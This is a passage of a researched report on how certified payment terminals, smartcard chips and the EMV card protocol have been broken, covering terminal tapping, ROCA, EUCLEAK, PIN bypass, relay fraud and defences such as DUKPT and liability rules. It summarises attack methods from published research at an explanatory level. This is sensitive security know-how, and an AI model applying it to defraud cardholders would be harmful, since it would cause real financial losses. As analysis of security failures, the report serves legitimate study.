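Some keys were also exposed in payment software used by one bank that the researchers worked with. Service providers usually write this software, not terminal makers, and the bank's provider had stored keys in the terminal's main operating system instead of its protected chip. Anyone who could read the terminal's files could use those keys to decrypt PINs in its log.

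Ingenico fixed the flaws, although the researchers say it took almost two years to reach the company and get confirmation. Verifone heard about its flaws at the end of 2019 and fixed them in 2020. Another researcher had presented several of the MX flaws at a hacker conference in 2017, and Stennikov and Yunusov found them still present in the latest models two years later. They write that PCI released an urgent update for Verifone terminals worldwide in November 2020. Positive Technologies estimated that up to 90% of the vulnerable Verifone terminals were still in service, and advised customers with models near the end of their life to ask for replacements.

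### Android terminals and other recent work

Newer terminals often run Android, the operating system used on many phones. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the Polish firm STM Cyber had examined Android terminals made by PAX, which were spreading rapidly in Poland. CERT Polska (2024), the Polish computer emergency team that helped coordinate disclosure, published five flaws in January. An attacker needed physical access to a USB port to exploit three of them, and had to be able to run commands on the terminal already to exploit the other two. STM Cyber withheld details of a sixth flaw, which let an attacker with system privileges gain full control. CERT Polska (2024) described it in another notice in October, after PAX had released a patch.

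SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities Expose PAX Payment Terminals to Hacking* reports that an attacker with full control of a terminal could change the amount of a purchase but could not read decrypted payment data. STM Cyber told PAX about the flaws in May 2023, and PAX confirmed and fixed all of them.

Earlier work on PAX terminals had gone further. Positive Technologies' *Vulnerabilities fixed in PAX POS terminals could be exploited to commit fraud* describes flaws that let an attacker with physical access intercept card data and PINs, and extract the encryption keys needed to send forged messages to the acquiring bank. PAX patched these flaws too. The two studies may have covered different models or software, so they don't prove that PAX's newer terminals protect keys better.

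In 2023 the researcher Aaron Christophel bypassed the tamper protection of a SumUp Solo, a small handheld terminal. The terminal erases its payment keys if anyone lifts the shield covering its sensitive parts. Christophel left the shield in place and reached two contacts beneath it with acupuncture needles, according to Hackaday's *Aaron Christophel Brings DOOM To Payment Terminal* (2023). The contacts gave him full control of the terminal's Linux system without a password, and he used it to run the video game Doom. His method resembles the needle attack on the Dione terminal fifteen years earlier, although he reached an operating system rather than a customer's PIN.

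Other researchers have taken control of terminals without opening them at all:

- *Exploring and Exploiting an Android “Smart POS” Payment Terminal*, a conference talk, describes full control of a popular Android model that survived restarts and did not trigger key erasure.
- SRLabs took over an Android terminal through flaws in its start-up process and missing security patches, starting from the USB port, and could intercept card data.
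- Bongiorni, in *Point of Fail*, started with photographs of a Worldline Yomani terminal that he had noticed while shopping. He eventually gained full control of one without a password, through a serial port and also over the network.

Full control of the operating system is serious, but its consequences depend on which processor handles PINs. If a separate processor runs the keypad, the card reader and the encryption, an attacker who controls the main system may be unable to see a PIN. If PINs pass through the main system, as in the Ingenico terminals of 2020, the attacker can read them without the encryption keys.

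### How criminals have tampered with terminals

In 2006 criminals tampered with terminals at Shell filling stations in Britain. Press reports at the time put the losses at more than £1 million. Shell withdrew its chip terminals and went back to magnetic strips for some months, according to the 2009 article. Magnetic strips were the older technology that made stolen card data so useful. Trintech, which had supplied the terminals, sold its terminal business to Verifone and left the market.

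In August 2008 Irish criminals posed as service engineers and installed Bluetooth bugs in supermarket terminals. They could later collect the recorded data by walking past the till. The 2009 article cites an *Irish Times* report whose headline says 9,000 cards were copied.

Two months later, police exposed a larger operation in which criminals had put small mobile-phone modules inside terminals during or soon after manufacture, before the terminals reached shops. The modules periodically sent card details and PINs to Pakistan by text message, and could also receive instructions. The *Daily Telegraph* reported that hundreds of altered terminals had gone to Britain and other European countries, and that investigators found them by weighing terminals, because the extra parts made them a few ounces heavier.

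Tamper response is much less useful against an attack during manufacture. The terminal has no payment keys to erase yet, and anyone with access to the production line may be able to alter it before its sensors are switched on. The shop then receives what looks like a new, sealed terminal, the bank loads real keys into it, and purchases go through normally.

Similar cases occurred in American shops. In May 2011 the craft chain Michaels found fewer than 90 altered PIN pads in 80 stores, after investigators had told it about fraudulent debit-card transactions. It replaced about 7,200 PIN pads. In October 2012 the bookseller Barnes & Noble announced that criminals had altered one PIN pad in each of 63 stores. It had already disconnected every PIN pad in its nearly 700 stores. Both companies evidently considered it safer to remove thousands of intact devices than to risk missing an altered one.

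Staff can prevent some of this tampering. Verifone calls posing as a technician one of the most consistently successful tactics against merchants, and advises staff to confirm any repair visit through a known contact before letting anyone touch a terminal. It also warns that tamper-responsive hardware doesn't help against swapped terminals if nobody checks serial numbers for months.

Terminals may be able to do more of this checking themselves. In July 2026, Verifone (2026) announced a US patent for software that detects tampering, including hidden skimmers, from changes in the radio signals around a terminal. The company says the method needs no new hardware. Customers and phones moving around a shop also disturb radio signals, so the method's value will depend heavily on how many false alarms it raises.

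### What failed in each case

The table sorts the cases by what failed, though some could fit in more than one row. The Dione terminal, for example, had an unprotected data line and also could not detect the drilling that reached it.

| What failed | Case | Access needed | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tamper response** | SumUp Solo, 2023 (Hackaday) | Terminal in hand, shield left in place | Control of the operating system |
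| **Unprotected path** | Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme, 2008 (Drimer and colleagues) | A few minutes with the terminal | Card details and PINs |
| **Software** | Artema Hybrid, 2012 (SRLabs) | Network, serial port or debugging port | Card details and PINs |
| | Three unnamed models, 2012 (WithSecure) | A malicious card or a network connection | Control of the payment program |
| | Ingenico Telium 2, 2020 (Stennikov and Yunusov) | Mostly physical | Card details and PINs, plus keys that one provider had stored badly |
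| | Verifone VX and MX, 2020 (Stennikov and Yunusov) | Physical | Card details and PINs |
| | PAX, earlier work (Positive Technologies) | Physical | Card details, PINs and encryption keys |
| | PAX, 2024 (SecurityWeek) | USB port, or existing access to the system | Power to change amounts, but no decrypted payment data |
| | Worldline Yomani (Bongiorni) | Serial port or network | Control of the operating system |
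| **Shared key** | Many models, 2015 (SRLabs) | One terminal with a weaker security module | Valid signatures for use against other models |
| **Supply chain** | Phone modules, 2008 (Drimer and colleagues) | Terminals during or soon after manufacture | Card details and PINs |
| **Control of terminals in shops** | Shell, 2006, and Irish supermarkets, 2008 (Drimer and colleagues) | Terminals in use | Card details, and PINs at least in some cases |
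| | Michaels, 2011, and Barnes & Noble, 2012 | PIN pads in use | Card details and PINs |

Only one row of the table covers tamper response, and even there Christophel avoided the sensor instead of disabling it. The criminal cases may include other tamper-response failures, but public accounts of the Irish and American cases don't explain how the thieves got electronics into terminals that should have stopped working when opened. The thieves may have bypassed the switches, or they may have put their own electronics in an empty shell, in which case the sensors were never tested.

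The table also lists few thefts of protected keys, but this is only limited evidence that the key storage works. The Cambridge researchers didn't need to attack the keys because they could read the PIN on a wire, and SRLabs had not yet tried in 2012. If designers blocked the easier attacks, researchers and criminals would have more reason to attack the key storage, and they might succeed more often.

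### Cases that nobody publishes

These cases can't show what share of certified terminals an attacker could break. By the time of the Cambridge study, manufacturers had offered more than 200 types of PIN entry device in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues describe the study as the first open evaluation of any of them. They chose two of the most widely used models, and later researchers also often picked popular terminals, so a less common model may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it.

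Published cases exaggerate how often a serious attempt to break a terminal succeeds, because researchers who fail have little to present at a conference. Evaluation laboratories must have seen many terminals resist attack, but their reports are confidential. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) also notes that tamper protection is usually designed and evaluated by companies rather than academics.

The record also leaves out successful attacks that nobody noticed. A good tap triggers no alarm and sometimes leaves no visible mark, so investigators usually have to start from stolen money and work back to a shop. The link is harder to find if a gang uses each terminal briefly, or sells the data to people who wait before using it. A bank or retailer that does find it may prefer to replace the terminals quietly. APACS claimed that few British terminals had been compromised, but it could count only the cases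 that somebody had discovered.

Merchants feared retribution from their banks if they helped to confirm a flaw, so Drimer and colleagues could work with them and other insiders only by protecting their identities. Criminals face fewer obstacles, since they can get terminals by setting up a fake shop. To encourage more independent testing, the researchers proposed mandatory rewards of $10,000 or $100,000 per vulnerability, depending on the level of evaluation. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay these rewards, so they would lose money when a careless laboratory missed a flaw.

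## How have certified chips and the card protocol failed?

A thief can extract the secret keys from a card's chip and build a copy, or he can leave the keys alone and exploit the protocol, the set of messages that the card, terminal and bank exchange. Researchers have broken certified chips several times, but none of the three best-known attacks was demonstrated on a payment card. Criminals have profited from failures of the protocol on real payment cards while every chip worked as certified.

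### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip

In February 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky told a security conference how he had broken a secure chip made by the German company Infineon. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) covered a chip family that Infineon also sold as a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that protects a computer's keys.

The attack required the chip itself and an ion-beam workstation. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and destroyed them to map their layers. He then found a way through the protective mesh of an intact chip without breaking its circuits. The chip encrypted data elsewhere, but its processor core had to handle instructions unencrypted, so he intercepted them there. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software, which, in CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*,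 he compared to a time bomb.

Tarnovsky's work on the chip took six months according to Redmondmag, and about nine according to *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010). He estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had worked out the method, he needed six or seven hours for each further chip.

He expected the method to work on the whole family, including chips in satellite TV equipment, the Xbox 360 and smartphones. Neither Redmondmag nor CBS News mentions payment cards. Infineon made chips for payment cards, but that does not show that any card in circulation used this chip, or that anyone attacked one.

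Infineon replied that it had known during testing that such an attack was possible. Independent tests had found that the attack required too much skill to be likely to affect many users. "You are just attacking one computer," said Joerg Borchert, vice president of its chip card and security division. That defence fits the certification rules, which allow a chip to pass with a known weakness if exploiting it is hard enough.

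By a rough count, Tarnovsky's attack might score 28 points on ENISA's current smartcard table, three short of the High band that EMVCo requires. Devising it took more than a month (5 points), one expert (5) and an ion-beam machine, counted here as bespoke (5). Repeating it takes under a day (3), an expert (4) and the same machine (6). If Tarnovsky used up more than 100 chips, which cost pennies each, the score would rise by three and the chip would pass.

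### ROCA and the predictable keys

Exploiting the next major failure required no contact with the chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that an Infineon software library had been generating weak RSA keys. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

An RSA key pair starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* is public, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Choosing random primes is slow on a small chip, and Infineon's library probably took a shortcut for speed. It constructed every prime in the form

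*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes, or more for longer keys. Everyone can know *M*, so only *k* and *a* are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* and *a* together contain only 99 bits of randomness.

Even 99 bits are too many to guess, but a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can reconstruct a prime once about half its bits are known. The researchers therefore guessed *a*, which gave them enough of the prime to calculate the rest. They also replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which left far fewer values of *a* to try. For a 2048-bit key, this cut the number of guesses from about 2^255 to 2^34, each taking roughly a fifth of a second.

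Nemec and colleagues estimated the cost of breaking one key as follows. These are worst cases, and the average is half as much.

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 years | Not feasible |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10^9 years | Not feasible |

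An attacker can divide the work among many machines, so work that takes 141 years on one core takes about seven weeks on a thousand. The 4096-bit keys are easier to break than the 3072-bit ones because the library used a different *M* for them.

The attacker needs only the public key, which owners often publish. Checking whether a key is vulnerable takes microseconds, so the attacker doesn't waste money trying to break sound ones.

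The flawed code dated from 2012 at the latest, so it went unnoticed for at least five years in products certified under the Common Criteria and the American standard FIPS 140-2. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library without source code, even for certification. They had no access to the code either, but they noticed odd statistical patterns in a large number of keys exported from cards and worked backwards to the formula that generated them. An evaluation laboratory could have run similar statistics, but laboratories mostly look for ways to extract a key from a chip, and a chip can protect a key well even if the key was badly chosen.

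The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens' keys, 55% were vulnerable, as were all 4,414 keys they checked from Estonia's e-residents, foreigners with a digital identity. The TPMs in 10 of 41 laptop models were also vulnerable. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that a product was at risk only if it used the fast method and generated its keys on the device. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* adds that encryption and signing were unaffected. That is true of the calculations, but an attacker who computed a user's private key could still decrypt messages or forge signatures with it.

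Computers were easier to repair than cards. When the flaw was announced in October 2017, Microsoft, Google, HP and other vendors had already released updates, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the research group that found it. Cards often hold the library in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. Card owners could still load a key generated elsewhere or switch to a less vulnerable key length. Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on 3 November and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

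EMVCo had approved the library for payment cards, but Nemec and colleagues found no vulnerable keys in the 13 payment cards they collected from four European countries. Six of the cards contained Infineon chips. The likely reason is that card makers usually load keys into cards during production instead of having each card generate its own.

Six cards are too few to rule out the vulnerability in payment cards with Infineon chips. If a third of those cards had been vulnerable, a random sample of six would still have missed the problem about 9% of the time. A vulnerability would have mattered because the 13 cards had short keys of 768 to 1024 bits. Breaking a vulnerable 1024-bit key would have cost at most $76, and a forger could have used the key to pass the checks of a terminal working offline, though not those of the issuing bank.

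### EUCLEAK and fourteen years of evaluations

In September 2024 the French firm NinjaLab published a side-channel attack on another part of Infineon's library. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrates it on a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to websites. An attacker who has the device for a few minutes can record its radio emissions, calculate a secret key and later log in as the owner. For many accounts, the attacker also needs the owner's password.

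The flaw is in Infineon's implementation of ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. Each signature uses a fresh random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signer's private key. The time Infineon's chip took to complete one step of signing depended on the random number. Infineon's software library disguised the number by multiplying it by another random value, but that value was too small to hide it.

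Roche first studied a cheap programmable card with a similar chip, whose keys he could choose. Manufacturers lend laboratories samples with known secrets for the same purpose, but anyone could buy this card. The project took two years, with long pauses, and Roche gave up on it at one point.

His equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The calculation then took about 24 hours, which he thought better software could cut to less than an hour. The attacker also has to open the YubiKey's plastic case, which takes minutes, and reclose it convincingly to keep the owner from noticing.

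Over 14 years, the vulnerable code had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. Later evaluations build on earlier ones and laboratories work from a shared catalogue of attacks, so these were not 80 independent searches. Roche believed that nobody had previously demonstrated a side-channel attack on this algorithm, which may explain why laboratories overlooked the vulnerability.

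But this is only a partial excuse, because by 2010 laboratories had good reason to look closely at timing. Engineers have known since the 1990s that a secret calculation should always take the same time, and Roche chose this step because its timing varied. According to *Tamper Resistance*, every smartcard on the market in 1998 proved highly vulnerable to a side channel in its power consumption, and the industry lost a couple of years developing defences.

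The missed attack was also well below the pass mark of High on the smartcard table. On a fairly generous estimate, it would score 25 points, six too few. Devising it would score 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for specialised equipment, and repeating it would score 4 for each.

Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had a working patch that uses a larger random value as a disguise. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had already switched new devices to its own library in May, but owners cannot update the firmware of older devices. Some products certified by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, needed updated software and a new certificate, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

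Roche considered every Infineon security chip running the library vulnerable and confirmed the leak on two newer families. He listed passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets among the products that might be at risk. He did not test a payment card, although Infineon designed the YubiKey's chip family for banking as well as identity documents.

The chip family alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that German identity cards used chips from the same family between 2013 and 2020, but that BSI said they were not vulnerable. A payment card would be exposed only if it used Infineon's code for a calculation that leaks in this way. The 13 cards in the ROCA sample all had RSA keys, which the demonstrated attack does not target. There is therefore no public evidence that EUCLEAK affects payment cards, though that is weaker than a test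 showing that it doesn't.

### Paying without the PIN

Protocol attacks can succeed without extracting any key. In 2010, Murdoch, Drimer, Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge described the best-known one in *Chip and PIN is Broken*. They placed a small device between a genuine card and the terminal. When the terminal sent a PIN to the card, the device intercepted it and replied that the PIN was correct. A thief with a stolen card could therefore type any four digits.

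The card never received a PIN, so its records were consistent with a purchase authorised by signature, while the terminal recorded that the PIN was correct. Each record made sense alone, and the terminal could not compare them because banks used their own formats for part of the card's data. The attack worked even when the terminal contacted the bank for approval, but not at British cash machines, which send the PIN to the bank instead of the card.

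The researchers' equipment was bulky, but they warned that criminals could shrink it. A French gang did so within about a year. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud, Naccache and colleagues, 2015) examines the gang's modified cards. The gang had cut chips out of stolen cards and wired each to a second chip that gave the false reply, then fitted both into the plastic body of another card. Investigators linked about 40 of these cards to roughly 7,000 purchases, worth a little under €600,000.

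The forged cards were evidence in a criminal case, so the researchers first studied them with X-rays rather than taking them apart. They reported that this version of the attack no longer worked because of a stronger form of card authentication and new checks in the payment network. A bank can also compare the card's record with the terminal's and decline the purchase if they disagree. This fix doesn't require a new chip design, but each bank has to receive the right data and check it.

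### When the unpredictable number is predictable

In *Chip and Skim* (2014), Bond, Choudary, Murdoch and colleagues reported that the "unpredictable number" some machines sent to cards was easy to predict. One clue was that, in a bank's logs of a disputed series of cash withdrawals in Mallorca, part of the number never changed and the rest behaved like a counter.

A criminal with brief access to a card, such as through a tampered terminal, can have it calculate codes for numbers that a particular cash machine will use later. He then presents the stored codes to that machine. The withdrawal looks to the bank as if the genuine card were present, although the criminal has copied only a few codes and not the card's key. The codes are tied to a date and an amount, so they are much less useful than a real clone.

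A better random number generator in the machine fixes this fault, but the researchers also identified a deeper problem in the protocol. The bank receives the number along with the card's code, but has no proof that the terminal chose the number. An attacker who controls the terminal's software, or its connection to the bank, could substitute a number for which he already has the card's code, even if the generator is good.

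### Contactless cards and relays

Contactless payment introduced new message formats and new mistakes. At ETH Zurich, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo built a mathematical model of EMV and used software to search it for violations of the protocol's security guarantees. In *The EMV Standard: Break, Fix, Verify*, released in 2020, they showed that Visa's contactless protocol did not protect the data a terminal uses to determine whether the customer still needs to enter a PIN. Using two phones to pass messages between card and terminal, they changed that data and made purchases above the PIN-free limit.

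The following year, in *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, the same researchers bypassed the PIN on Mastercard cards. They made the terminal treat a Mastercard as a Visa card, then used the earlier flaw. Mastercard introduced countermeasures, and the researchers' tests confirmed that these blocked the attack. The researchers also proposed changes for Visa that would need new terminal software but no new cards. It is less clear how widely those changes were adopted.

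A relay attack is simpler because the attacker doesn't have to alter anything. The attacker puts one device near the victim's card and another near a distant terminal, and the devices pass messages between the card and the terminal. Every signature and code is genuine, so neither stronger keys nor a chip that nobody can open would stop the attack.

Criminals now carry out relay attacks with ordinary Android phones. *SuperCard X* (2025), by the Italian security firm Cleafy, describes a service that rents out the necessary software. Victims get a message that appears to come from their bank, and a caller then persuades them to install an app and hold their card against their phone. The app sends the card's replies to the phone of an accomplice, who uses them at a shop or cash machine. The caller may also talk the victim into revealing the PIN. By October 2025 the security firm Zimperium had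 counted more than 760 malicious apps that misused phones' contactless functions.

The obvious technical defence against relay fraud is to time the card's reply, because a relay over the internet adds delay. Mastercard's contactless specification includes an optional timing check, but it works only if both the card and the terminal support it. Relay fraud therefore remains possible with many cards, and banks must rely largely on spotting unusual purchases and warning customers.

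### What an attacker has to repeat

These attacks differ most in what they demand for each additional victim.

| Attack | Needed for each further victim | Repair for devices in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky, 2010 | The chip, an ion-beam machine and six or seven hours | None reported |
| ROCA, 2017 | A public key and computing time | Updates for many computers, new keys for cards |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | The device for a few minutes | Depends on whether the product can take new software |
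| PIN bypass, 2010 | A stolen card | Checks by banks and networks |
| Predictable numbers, 2014 | Brief access to a card | Better terminal software, for part of the problem |
| Contactless PIN bypass, 2020 and 2021 | A stolen card, or one within reach | Confirmed for Mastercard, less clear for Visa |
| Relay fraud | A card held near a phone | Timing checks where card and terminal support them |

An invasive or side-channel attack has to be repeated on every chip. Tarnovsky's method would cost $600 to $700 per chip in machine time, plus the expert's labour. This assumes the ion-beam rental price of about $100 an hour given in *Tamper Resistance*. Spreading the $200,000 development cost over a thousand chips would add $200 to each. The attacker would also have to obtain a thousand chips and spend more than 6,000 hours on them. EUCLEAK is far quicker, but it still requires the attacker to get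 hold of each device.

A key-generation flaw is a class break, because the same mathematical shortcut works on every affected key and the attacker can work from anywhere. But ROCA shows that a class break can be expensive. Breaking a 1024-bit key cost $38 on average, so breaking a thousand would have cost about $38,000. Breaking a thousand 2048-bit keys would have cost about $20 million. If researchers or criminals later improve the method, every vulnerable key still in use immediately becomes cheaper to break.

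Protocol flaws are class breaks too, since the same trick works on every card that follows the flawed rules. The thief may still need a stolen card each time, but not a laboratory. The French gang's cards exploited a flaw in the protocol's messages, so a chip that was harder to open would not have stopped them.

When chips share a secret, an attacker who breaks one can compromise them all, which is known as a class break. *Tamper Resistance* contrasts bank cards with pay-TV cards, which often had a common key. An attacker who broke one pay-TV card could make and sell any number of copies, but breaking a bank card lets them steal from only one account.

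### Why criminals rarely clone bank-card chips

It is hard to find well-documented cases of criminals extracting the keys from a bank card's chip and building a working copy. The French gang's choice to steal real cards and solder their chips into forgeries is better evidence that the chips resist copying than the lack of documented cases. Relay gangs similarly persuade customers to present real cards. Both groups had technical skill and a reason to prefer clones, which would work without access to the original card, so breaking the chips was apparently too expensive for them.

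Specialists' estimates also suggest that breaking a good smartcard is expensive, though the cost may be falling. In 2007 Anderson thought it could take a year and more than a million dollars, and might still fail. By 2020 he reported that commercial laboratories in China would reconstruct a typical smartcard's circuits for about $30,000, and that researchers could read a chip's entire memory with only a few errors. He expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to a few thousand.

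Even a few thousand dollars is a lot to spend on attacking one bank account, particularly if the customer may block the card the next day. Clones are therefore rare partly because of how banks distribute keys, so their rarity is weaker evidence of how the chips would fare against someone with more to gain. Pay-TV pirates had more to gain, and they broke one generation of cards after another in the 1990s. Attackers can also obtain keys without attacking the chip. Anderson cites Edward Snowden's disclosure that the British intelligence agency GCHQ obtained the keys of millions of phone SIM cards by hacking the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load the keys.

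Some cloned cards could also be missing from banks' fraud statistics. The predictable-number attack produces a withdrawal that looks like a genuine chip transaction, and so would a perfect copy of the chip. In either case, a bank that trusts its chips may conclude that the customer made the withdrawal or was careless with the PIN, and so not record the fraud as cloning.

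## What limits the damage when a certified device is broken?

Payment companies expect some terminals and cards to be broken, so they arrange keys, spending limits and contracts to make any one broken device worth little to a thief. A thief who gets into a terminal without triggering erasure should be able to decrypt only the PINs that customers type into it afterwards, and he has to turn those into money before a bank notices.

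### A new key for every purchase

If each terminal has its own keys, a thief who extracts them from a terminal in one shop learns nothing about customers in another. Many terminals, including Verifone's C680, also use derived unique key per transaction (DUKPT), which changes the key after every purchase. DUKPT derives the keys with one-way calculations, so a thief can't work backward from the current keys to decrypt earlier PINs.

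The acquiring bank keeps one base key in a hardware security module and combines it with each terminal's serial number to calculate an initial key for that terminal. The terminal uses the initial key to calculate a small stock of numbered keys, then erases the initial key. During each purchase, the terminal uses the next key in order, sometimes calculates later keys from it, and then deletes it.

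Here is the sequence for a scaled-down terminal that starts with keys 1, 2 and 4:

| Purchase | Key used, then deleted | Later keys calculated from it | Keys left in the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | None | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 1 | None | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3 | None | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | 5 | None | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | None | None |

The terminal sends its serial number and the number of the purchase with each encrypted PIN. The bank uses these to recalculate the key from the base key, so it doesn't have to store separate keys for every terminal.

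Suppose a thief extracts the keys after purchase 4. He finds keys 5 and 6, and can calculate key 7 from key 6, so he can decrypt later PINs for as long as the terminal stays in service. But keys 1 to 4 are gone, so he can't read the first four encrypted messages even if he recorded them. A real terminal using the original version of DUKPT starts with 21 keys, which last for about a million purchases.

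DUKPT is the only method of this kind that the PCI Security Standards Council recognises, but terminals don't have to use it. On the form in the council's *PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), a manufacturer can instead declare that the terminal uses a master key. The bank sends such a terminal temporary keys encrypted under the master key. A thief who records months of messages and later extracts the master key can decrypt the temporary keys, and with them the old PINs.

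DUKPT still depends on keeping the base key secret, because anyone who stole it could calculate the keys of every terminal that relies on it. But the base key stays in the bank's own building rather than on a shop counter with the terminal. DUKPT also doesn't help against a bug that records the PIN before the terminal encrypts it, which is how most published attacks on terminals worked.

### From stolen data to stolen money

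Online authorisation makes it much harder for a thief with card details and a PIN to forge a card. Terminals authenticated the cheapest early chip cards by checking a signature that never changed. Criminals in France copied such signatures onto counterfeit chips that accepted any PIN, though on a small scale. These forgeries fail the issuing bank's check as soon as the terminal goes online. The bank also has a record of whether the customer has reported the card stolen, which an offline terminal may lack.

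Spending limits restrict how much a thief can take before anyone reacts. With a daily limit of £300 on cash withdrawals, a thief who has a working card and its PIN needs a week to take £2,100. Contactless cards typically allow only small purchases without a PIN, and only a few in a row.

Banks also look for purchases that don't fit a customer's habits. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and lost £594.9 million. It stopped about 69% of attempted card fraud by value. The prevented amount is less certain than the loss, because nobody knows how much a blocked thief would have spent. Once a bank confirms a fraud, it cancels the card, so stolen details lose their value quickly.

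Merchants can limit the damage by finding a bugged terminal early. The PCI Data Security Standard requires them to keep a list of their terminals, inspect the terminals periodically for tampering or substitution, and train staff to recognise both. If a bugged terminal reads 200 cards a day, an inspection that finds the bug after a week rather than 90 days limits the theft to 1,400 cards instead of 18,000.

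| Defence | What one opened terminal yields without it | What it yields with it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | PINs from every terminal with the same key | PINs from that terminal |
| A new key for each purchase | Later PINs, and earlier ones if the thief recorded the messages | Later PINs only |
| Online authorisation | Forged chip cards that work in offline terminals | Card details for use online, or on a copied magnetic strip where banks still accept one |
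| Spending limits | Up to the whole balance of each account | A limited sum per day |
| Monitoring and cancellation | Use of each card until the customer complains | Use of each card until the bank notices, often sooner |
| Inspection | Data for as long as the bug works | Data until an inspection finds the bug |

Most of these defences still work if the terminal's tamper response fails, and banks can improve them without replacing any terminals. They are weakest in online shops, where a thief may need only the card details. European banks now usually ask online shoppers for a second proof of identity, such as approval on their phone. UK Finance reports that criminals respond by persuading customers to read out their one-time passcodes.

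### Who pays for the fraud

When a customer disputes a payment, her bank can issue a chargeback, which reverses the payment and reclaims the money from the shop's bank. The shop's bank normally then takes it from the shop. The card networks' rules determine who bears the final loss, and the networks have used those rules to get old equipment replaced.

The card networks' main tool is the liability shift. In the United States, the law professors Cooper and Zywicki explain, the networks made whichever side had not adopted chips liable for the resulting fraud, without a government mandate. Suppose a thief copies a card's magnetic stripe and uses the copy in a shop. If the card has a chip but the shop has no chip reader, the shop pays. If the shop has a chip reader but the bank never issued the customer a chip card, the bank pays. A shop can therefore weigh the price of a new terminal against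 the chargebacks it expects.

The incentive works slowly. Most American firms missed the deadline of 1 October 2015, according to eWeek's *EMV Liability Shift Still Leaves Missing Pieces*. The networks also gave cash machines and fuel pumps two more years, although Electronic Payments International calls them a chronic source of skimming worldwide. It reports that attacks on debit cards at American cash machines reached their highest level in at least 20 years between January and April 2015. Criminals were thus already attacking machines that got extra time, though the delay can't have caused that rise, which came before the shift began.

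A liability shift also rewards a shop for accepting chips, not for having a terminal that resists tampering. If a gang bugs a terminal in one shop and uses cards forged from the stolen data in another, the second shop or the customer's bank bears the loss. The shop with the bugged terminal pays only if investigators trace the theft to it and the network penalises its bank.

Even then, using the terminal may not have broken the rules that the penalty enforces. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does use of an expired PTS device affect my PCI DSS* explains that the Data Security Standard does not require approved terminals, although some networks do.

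Cooper and Zywicki argue that a payment system should not aim for zero fraud, because beyond some point prevention costs consumers more than it saves them. They therefore thought chips were worthwhile but compulsory PINs would probably be wasteful. The argument is reasonable if whoever chooses the level of security also pays for the remaining fraud, which was not always the case in Britain.

### When customers bore the loss

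When Britain adopted chip and PIN, banks changed their terms so that merchants paid for disputed purchases made without a PIN. If the records showed that a chip and the correct PIN had been used, banks often blamed the customer for being careless or dishonest. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch warned in *Chip and Spin*, as the scheme went live, that customers had the most to lose.

In 2009 a county court in Nottingham heard one such dispute, between Mr Job and his bank, Halifax. Eight withdrawals over eight days in 2006 had taken £2,100 from his account. He said he had never lost the card or told anyone the PIN. The bank's records indicated a genuine chip and the correct PIN, but Halifax had kept the card's cryptographic codes for only 180 days, so nobody could check them again.

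The judge found for the bank, partly because there were no known successful attacks on such transactions and partly because Mr Job regularly used the two cash machines involved. He stressed that his decision had no wider significance.

The first of those reasons has looked weaker since researchers published the predictable-number attack in 2014, because a bank's records of a withdrawal made with it look genuine. That doesn't show Mr Job was a victim of fraud.

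A bank's records can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Murdoch and Anderson report in *Security Protocols and Evidence* that a bank may record a magnetic-strip payment as chip and PIN, or an insider may issue a duplicate card. One customer whose card was stolen in Turkey could not get a refund because the merchant had reported that a PIN was used. He later obtained the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed.

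Murdoch and Anderson also cite the British Crime Survey for 2008/09, in which 44% of card-fraud victims did not get all their money back. That figure covers every kind of card fraud, so it doesn't measure how many people lost money because a bank trusted a chip. Murdoch was Mr Job's expert witness, so he was not a neutral observer of these disputes.

European law changed in the customer's favour, though less than first proposed. A 2005 draft directive stated that a record of the card's use would not be enough to prove that the customer had authorised a payment. The version passed in 2007 stated that it would "not necessarily" be enough. Its 2015 replacement kept that phrase but also required the bank to supply supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence.

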